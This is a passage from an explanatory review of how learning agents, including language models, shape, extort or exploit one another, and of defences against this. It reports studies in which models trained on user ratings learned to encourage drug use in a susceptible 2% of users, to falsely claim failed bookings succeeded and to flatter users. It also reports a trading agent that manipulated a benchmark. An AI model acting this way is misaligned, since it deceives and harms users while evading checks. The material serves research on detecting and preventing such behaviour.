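The stakes were small. A participant who never invested would have earned $2 on top of a 40-cent fee. Participants couldn't take their money to another partner, and the adversary controlled everything they received in return. A commercial service controls much less of a person's life, but it can observe that person for years rather than for ten rounds.

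### Training on users' approval

A company could end up with a system that influences its users without setting out to build one. Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each iteration, the model held conversations, received ratings and trained on them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations in four settings:

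- In therapy-like conversations, the model encouraged drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement.
- When a booking failed, it claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked for advice about a harmful activity, it left out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to go ahead.
- In political conversations, it agreed strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

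Most real users wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2% would. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the rest appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour from user ratings.

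Most of this was not shaping in the sense used here, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns and the simulated users carried nothing over between conversations. The model learned what a fixed population would reward, much as the Qwen agent described earlier learned the weaknesses of a frozen opponent. The advice setting was closer to shaping, because the model influenced what users did and then benefited from their later ratings, but the researchers describe that set-up as unrealistic.

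They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They expect better training methods to make manipulation over long periods more effective. This is plausible given how much M-FOS gained from looking ahead, but their experiments don't confirm it.

The main weakness of this evidence is its lack of real users. Williams and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human evaluators' ratings led models to convince those evaluators that wrong answers were right. A user's ratings may be easier to exploit than an evaluator's, because the model often has information about the user.

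*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more than people did, on average. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The same comparison found that such behaviour is rewarded in the data developers use to teach models human preferences. But researchers still dispute whether models flatter users before they are trained on this data, so approval ratings may not be the only cause.

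*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a study in which flattering AI made participants' views more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent. Yet participants judged the flattering replies to be of higher quality and were more willing to use the AI again. *SWAY* (2026) summarises evidence that sycophantic models can make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

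Some users notice when a chatbot flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many of the users it studied saw ChatGPT's flattery as a business decision to keep people engaged. Others blamed the training process or the users themselves.

### Unequal bargaining between agents

If people let AI agents buy and sell for them, those with weaker agents could lose money on every deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate with each other over the prices of electronics, cars and property. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost and only the buyer received the buyer's budget.

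The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared it with three weaker models on the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Weak buyers facing the strong seller paid about 1 to 2% more than a strong buyer did. Weak sellers facing the strong buyer accepted prices about 7 to 14% lower than a strong seller got. These sellers' profits fell by a larger percentage than their prices, because a seller also has to cover the wholesale cost.

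Weak buyers probably lost less than weak sellers because prices had little room to rise. Two strong agents settled on average only 6% below the retail price, so a buyer who got no discount would have paid just slightly more. A seller could be talked down a long way before reaching its wholesale cost.

Weaker agents also broke their owners' rules. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models stayed below 5%. Many buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to do so only if necessary. Some sellers then based their price on the budget, and buyers paid more than the retail price.

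These models are now old, but newer ones showed a similar gap in a market for real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each agent had $100 to spend and negotiated without consulting the employee it represented. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The company also ran three parallel markets whose deals it didn't carry out. In two of these, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model, or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. One broken bicycle sold to the same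 buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

### Did the losing side notice?

Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with the Opus deals, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

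After seeing the results of all four markets, participants also ranked them without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. A sample this small could miss a moderate preference for Opus. Participants may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. The evidence is therefore fairly good that they overlooked unequal prices, but weaker that they were indifferent to the overall outcome.

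Telling an agent to bargain hard also had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got higher prices mainly because they had asked for more to begin with. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompt their agents affects performance.

### A better bargainer is not necessarily a shaper

None of these advantages is evidence that one agent changed how another learned. Zhu and colleagues tested each pair of models in separate negotiations, so what happened in one could not affect the next. The agents in Project Deal were existing Claude models with instructions for each participant, and nobody had trained the Opus agents to influence how Haiku agents would bargain later.

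A shaper might get worse terms at first. For example, a buyer's agent could overpay for its first few orders until a seller's agent came to depend on its business. In a single negotiation, the overpayment would look like poor bargaining.

Researchers could test for shaping by having two agents trade repeatedly, once with the weaker agent's memory intact and once with it wiped after each deal. If the stronger agent's advantage grew only when the weaker one could remember, the advantage would probably come from what the weaker agent had learned.

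### The case for concern

Hammond and colleagues argue that the conditions for such problems will become more common. Agents that adapt while in use have a competitive advantage, so companies have a reason to deploy them, and these agents will increasingly interact with each other. People with stronger agents, or more of them, could then persuade, outbargain or exploit people with weaker ones. Hammond and colleagues discuss this as "agentic inequality", which could widen if users can get better results by paying for more computing power when an agent runs.

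Exploitation could happen without anyone planning it. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a trading agent trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading others about the market. They also expect several recommendation systems to entrench a user's views faster than one would, because each adapts to beliefs that the others have already influenced.

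Their report also covers extortion in the ordinary sense, such as threatening to publish private information or disable a computer system. The victim only has to believe the threat, not learn from repeated encounters. This kind of extortion therefore doesn't depend on the mathematics of extortion in repeated games, and evidence for either kind is not evidence for the other.

In their February 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues saw no real transfer of opponent shaping to language-model agents. The ShapeLLM experiment has since achieved it, but only between small models in simple games. Hammond and colleagues also wrote that most of the risks they covered had not yet emerged. They argue from incentives and separate examples, and describe no observed case of a deployed agent shaping another to exploit it.

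### Exit, competition and reputation

A learner that can leave has some power over the shaper. A long relationship gives the shaper more time to influence the learner, but it also means the shaper loses more if the learner leaves. Suppose an investor in the game that Dezfouli and colleagues used hands over all 20 units every round, but would leave for good if the other player returned nothing. The other player can return half of the tripled amount and keep 30 units each round, or take all 60 once. Returning half earns more if the player expects more than one further round.

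This protection fails if the learner doesn't notice the bad treatment or has no better partner available. It can even help the extorter. In the student experiment described earlier, extortion became much more common when one player could replace a partner who resisted.

AI assistants could make it easier for individual customers to leave a bad deal by continually searching for better products and services. Hammond and colleagues discuss this "hyper-switching" as a risk because it could cause sudden mass withdrawals from banks. But users may find it harder to leave the assistant itself, since a replacement would have to learn their preferences from scratch.

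Competition limits how much an exploiter can take if customers can tell which offer is better. Hammond and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition between platforms that depend on data can be much weaker than ordinary competition. Competition for users' approval could also make flattery worse, because people prefer systems that flatter them.

An agent's reputation could reveal a pattern that a learner can't see in its own dealings with that agent. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving AI agents unique identifiers so that others could track how each one behaves. This would require monitoring, which raises privacy problems. An agent might also profit from a reputation for carrying out its threats.

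Average ratings would be a poor basis for such a system. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy model that gave appropriate advice to 98% of its users and harmed only the 2% who rewarded it for doing so.

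## How can a learner protect itself?

A learner can usually keep an opponent from pushing it below the mutual-defection payoff, but it can't force a fair split on an extortioner that never changes its strategy. If the extortioner is also adapting, the learner can respond so that the extortioner gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share. Several defences do this, and others limit what an opponent can gain by steering the learner.

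### Making greed unprofitable

Press and Dyson fixed the extortioner's strategy and let the victim adapt. Chen and Fu reversed this. Their victim plays a fixed strategy, while the extortioner adjusts its extortion factor χ and scale parameter φ to raise its own score. They call the victim's strategy "unbending" if it meets two conditions:

- The extortioner's score doesn't depend on φ.
- The extortioner's score falls whenever χ rises.

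The extortioner then does best by lowering χ towards 1, which is an even split.

Generous strategies are unbending, as are all other ZD strategies with χ above 1 and an anchor above P. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Y plays the generous strategy with a factor of 3. X's strategy keeps X's surplus at χ times Y's, where χ is X's factor, while Y's strategy keeps Y's shortfall from 3 at three times X's. Only one pair of scores satisfies both relations, and it gives X a surplus of 4χ/(3χ − 1).

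| X's extortion factor | X's score against the generous player | Generous player's score | X's score against a full cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1.80 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.14 | 4.13 |

A greedier X takes a larger share in both cases. But the generous player cooperates less when X cooperates less, so the total shrinks faster than X's share grows.

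A very greedy extortioner has little incentive to lower χ. X gains 0.10 points a round by lowering χ from 3 to 2, but only 0.005 by lowering it from 10 to 9. An extortioner that estimates its score from a few hundred rounds would probably miss the second gain. The incentive is even weaker against tit-for-tat, which holds X to 1 point a round at every χ above 1, so X gains nothing until the split is exactly even.

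Chen and Fu also tested opponents that were free to stop extorting. These opponents based each move only on Y's last move and improved their strategies in small steps, in a game where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 4. Against unbending ZD strategies, they reached full cooperation from every starting point. Against some other unbending strategies, they ended up either cooperating or constantly defecting, depending on where they started.

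### When extortioners lose

Win-stay, lose-shift is not unbending with the usual payoffs. An extortioner's score against it rises from 2 towards 2.67 as χ grows, so the extortioner gains by demanding more. The result reverses when T + S is below 2P, as in Chen and Fu's game with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3, where win-stay, lose-shift outscored the extortioner.

The two players never return to mutual cooperation once they have left it. After mutual defection, the win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates and the extortioner defects. Every later round is therefore either mutual defection, worth 0 to the pair, or one player defecting alone, worth −1 to the pair. Together they average less than if both always defected, and the extortioner bears most of the loss. As χ rises from 2 to 10, the extortioner's average falls from −0.45 to −0.64, while its opponent's improves from −0.23 to −0.06.

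This protects against extortion but not against cruder exploitation. In the same game, a player that always defects against win-stay, lose-shift earns 2 and 0 in alternate rounds. It averages 1, the same as under mutual cooperation, while its opponent averages −1.5. A generous strategy is safer in the usual game, because at χ = 3 a player that always defects against it earns only 2.23, compared with the 3 it would earn by cooperating.

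Chen and Fu caution that, in practice, a player may find it hard to detect extortion during play and may give up resisting too soon. A player that adopts an unbending strategy from the start doesn't need to detect extortion, but it has stopped learning.

### Valuing fairness and joint gain

A learner can also keep adapting but change what it tries to improve. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, by McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, compares selfish learners with learners that value fairness and joint gain. At each step, both kinds consider a small random change to their strategy. A selfish learner keeps the change if it raises its own score. A fairness-minded learner randomly applies one of two tests:

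- **Efficiency:** it keeps the change if the two players' total score rises.
- **Fairness:** it keeps the change if the gap between their scores shrinks.

The probability of using the efficiency test is

exp[−gap² / (2σ²)]

where σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. In the main experiments σ was 0.1. The learner then always pursues efficiency when the scores are equal, does so 61% of the time at a gap of 0.1 points, and almost never does so at a gap of 0.3.

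With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6% of 100,000 runs, and most of the other runs ended in mutual defection. When one of the two was fairness-minded, most runs ended in cooperation. Such a pair also reliably escaped mutual defection when both players started as constant defectors, while two selfish learners never escaped it from that start.

The fairness-minded learner begins to escape mutual defection because the two scores are equal there, so it looks for changes that raise the total. It starts to cooperate occasionally, which lowers its own score. As a gap opens between the scores, the learner uses its fairness test to pick strategies that stop the partner from getting ahead, so it learns to cooperate conditionally. Once cooperating raises the selfish partner's score, that partner learns to cooperate too.

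A learner needs both the fairness test and the efficiency test. Learners that valued only fairness reached equal but low scores, and those that valued only efficiency cooperated unconditionally while their partners defected. Combining fairness with selfishness worked about as badly as selfishness alone.

Even with this improvement, the fairness-minded learner did not earn more than a selfish partner in any game that McAvoy and colleagues studied. Selfish learning can still die out, because selfish learners do badly with each other.

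Whether fairness-minded learning survives depends on how long learners have to adapt before evolution selects among them by score. In a large simulated population, selfish learning won if the players had fewer than about 20 learning steps. With somewhat more, the outcome depended on which rule was more common at the start. With about 60 or more, fairness-minded learning took over even from an initial share of 0.1%. It had no such advantage in games where selfish learners already achieved the highest total score, even if they divided it unequally.

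McAvoy and colleagues then compared these rules with the German students who had played against computer programs. In the first three rounds, students cooperated 31.3% of the time with both the strong extortioner and the strongly generous program. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 33.3% of the time with the extortioner and 85.4% with the generous program. Simulated selfish learners came to cooperate with both programs, while simulated fairness-minded learners cooperated fully only with the generous one.

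The students therefore behaved more like the fairness-minded learners, but they may not have been weighing fairness against joint gain, since simple reciprocity could explain much of the difference. With the milder programs, the students' average cooperation rates (39.5% and 64.8%) did not differ significantly.

The rule has two weaknesses as a defence. First, the learner has to know whether a change would help or hurt its partner, so a partner might mislead it by misreporting its payoffs. Second, the simulations tested the rule against selfish learners, not trained shapers. A shaper might be able to exploit the fairness-minded learner's predictable responses, just as M-FOS exploited those of naive learners.

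### Learning to shape in return

A learning-aware agent can resist an opponent that tries to shape it. Awareness alone is not enough, since M-FOS exploited LOLA in one of its two versions by planning further ahead. Advantage Alignment, which produced the robust language-model agents described earlier, does not simulate the opponent's next learning step.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, assume that the opponent tries to maximise its own return and chooses better actions more often. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turns out than the player's average in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

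β × γ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × (the opponent's current advantage)

β sets how much this term matters, and γ is the discount factor. This term teaches the agent to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma its strategy resembles tit-for-tat.

Duque and colleagues also tested the method in Commons Harvest, a game where seven agents eat apples that stop growing back once there are none left nearby. Five copies of their agent played with two exploiters. The copies scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0, and the next best method scored 0.94. The 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs, so an average run may do worse.

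Piche and colleagues measured what a language model loses by protecting itself this way. Besides Trust-and-Split, they used Split No-Comm, in which two players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. The table shows average scores per round against a greedy opponent.

| Player facing a greedy opponent | Split No-Comm: player, opponent | Trust-and-Split: player, opponent |
|---|---|---|
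| Cooperator | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Another greedy player | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

Against a greedy opponent, Advantage Alignment earned 0.5 points less than a greedy player did in the first game and 1.3 less in the second. Two Advantage Alignment agents playing each other earned 109.8 each in the first game and 41.6 in the second, far more than two greedy players did. The small loss against greedy opponents is worth accepting if the agent expects to meet other cooperative agents often enough.

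Prompting an untrained model to play like tit-for-tat required no training, but it produced robust cooperation only in the prisoner's dilemma. The trained version needs both players' rewards, but only during training. It also didn't transfer easily to another model. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings on Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three training runs broke down.

The defence can also turn into exploitation. Against unconditional cooperators in Split No-Comm, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 134 and their partners 102.7.

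The naive learner described earlier, which failed to exploit an Advantage Alignment agent, trained against a frozen version of that agent. A frozen agent can't be shaped because it doesn't learn, so the result doesn't show whether a shaper like M-FOS could exploit the agent while it is still learning.

### Guarantees against steering

No-regret learners eventually do as well as the best single action in hindsight, but this guarantee doesn't always stop an opponent from steering them. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) names two popular no-regret algorithms that opponents can manipulate, Multiplicative Weights and Follow-The-Regularized-Leader.

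*Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, by Deng, Schneider and Sivan, shows how with a small game. The version below uses specific numbers and lists the steering player's payoff first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steering player plays Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Steering player plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the steering player plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, and the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far.

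1. During the first 500 rounds, Left earns slightly more than Right, so the learner plays Left.
2. Bottom makes Left costly, and after about five more rounds the learner switches to Right.
3. Middle is now the best reply, but it would have lost 500 points in the first half. Its total doesn't catch up with Right's until the game ends.

The steering player earns about 990 points, or 0.99 a round, whereas no fixed strategy could earn it more than 0 against a learner that finds its best response. The learner earns about 0, the same as if it had played Middle or Right in every round. It therefore has no regret in the standard sense, although it would have earned 495 more points by playing Middle each time it played Right.

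Swap regret measures how much a learner could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. A no-swap-regret learner could have gained almost nothing this way, so each of its actions is close to the best reply to the opponent's average behaviour in the rounds where the learner used it. The opponent could have got the same response by committing to that average behaviour, so it gains nothing extra by changing strategy over time. Deng and colleagues proved that the opponent's long-run average payoff can't exceed its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by committing to a fixed strategy against a learner that best-responds.

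In general, a learner needs low swap regret to protect itself. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that if an algorithm doesn't have low swap regret, there is some game in which an opponent can beat the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) states that every no-regret algorithm that resists such manipulation must also be a no-swap-regret algorithm. These algorithms are not hard to obtain, since *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a method for converting any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret algorithm.

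In the prisoner's dilemma, the effect of a no-regret guarantee depends on what the learner chooses between. If it judges each move separately, defection always looks better, so it ends up defecting in almost every round. Other players then can't exploit it or cooperate with it.

Suppose the learner instead chooses a whole strategy for each episode, and always defecting is one of its options. Always defecting earns at least 1 a round against any opponent, so a no-regret learner must average about 1 or more in the long run. This rules out results like M-FOS's, where the learner earned less than the mutual-defection payoff. It also limits the shaper to an average of 4.33 a round, because any higher average would leave the learner with less than 1.

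But the most extreme extortion strategy also earns 4.33 against a player that always cooperates. The guarantee stops a shaper from profiting by changing strategy at the right moments, although the shaper can still take almost the entire surplus.

The guarantee can also take a long time to matter. For a standard no-regret algorithm, Hartline gives the following limit on average regret:

2h × √(ln k / n)

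Here h is the highest payoff, k the number of options and n the number of decisions. Suppose the learner chooses among the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. After 100 episodes, the limit is 1.67 points a round, more than the 1 point the learner could have secured by defecting. After 10,000 episodes, it is 0.17. The learner must also be able to work out what each of the 16 strategies would have earned.

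### Restricting what it learns, and from whom

The simplest way to avoid being shaped is to stop learning from the opponent. A developer can freeze a model's weights or clear its memory after each deal. But a frozen model keeps whatever weaknesses it has. The frozen GPT-OSS-120B, for example, couldn't learn from its losses to the smaller Qwen agent. Freezing is therefore safer once training has made the model hard to exploit.

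Retraining a model occasionally is a compromise, but it creates a delay like the one that M-FOS exploited. An opponent that knew the schedule could cooperate while the developer collected data, then defect after the update. Irregular updates that use data from many partners would make this strategy harder, because no single partner could control what the model learned or know when it would change.

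Varied partners also help during training. Piche and colleagues trained their agents partly against earlier versions of themselves. Without those older opponents, average scores in Split No-Comm fell from 111.4 to 82.7, about what greedy players earn. But agents trained with the older opponents and without the Advantage Alignment term still became greedy.

A learner could also copy a "friend", meaning someone in the same position, instead of learning from its own opponent. In *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, Ueda (2025) proved that two simple ways of copying a friend guarantee the imitator at least the friend's score only if the payoff for each move doesn't depend on what anyone else does. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet this condition. For example, a friend who always cooperates with a fair partner earns 3, but a learner who copies that behaviour with an extortioner with χ = 3 earns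 only 1.91.

A simpler precaution is for the learner to set a minimum acceptable payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could switch to constant defection whenever its recent average payoff fell below the mutual-defection payoff. This would have limited the losses of the learners that faced M-FOS and the language-model shaper. It would not help against a ZD extortioner, which keeps its victim's payoff above that minimum, and it could end cooperation with a good partner after a run of mistakes.

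### If the extortioner never changes

Any learner that refuses an unfair split scores lower than it would by accepting, if the extortioner's strategy is fixed. The next table shows the loss at χ = 3. The last column shows how many rounds of mutual cooperation would make up for 100 rounds of resistance if the extortioner then conceded an even split.

| Y's response | Y's score | X's score | Rounds to recover |
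|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 | – |
| Generous, χ = 3 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 38 |
| Generous, χ = 1.5 | 1.29 | 1.86 | 57 |
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83 |

Y loses less with the more generous responses, but they give X less incentive to concede. X gains 2 points a round by conceding to a player who would otherwise always defect, but only 0.5 by conceding to the generous player with χ = 3.

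A learner that values fairness can end up with almost as little as one that refuses outright. With a tolerance of 0.1, it is as likely to pursue fairness as efficiency once the gap between the two players' payoffs reaches 0.12 points. If it settled near that point at χ = 3, its surplus would be about 0.06, compared with the 0.91 it could earn by giving in.

A learner usually can't tell in advance whether the extortioner will adapt, but in a long relationship it can find out at a relatively small loss. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and Y plays the generous strategy with χ = 3 for the first 100. Y loses about 41 points by doing this. If X then switches to an even split, Y gains about 982 points over the remaining rounds. Resisting is therefore worthwhile if the chance that X will concede is above about 4%.

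X does better by waiting if it knows that Y will give in after 100 rounds. X loses 50 points by waiting instead of conceding at once, but then earns about 655 more over the remaining 900 rounds than it would from an even split. Y's resistance works better if X can't tell when it will end.
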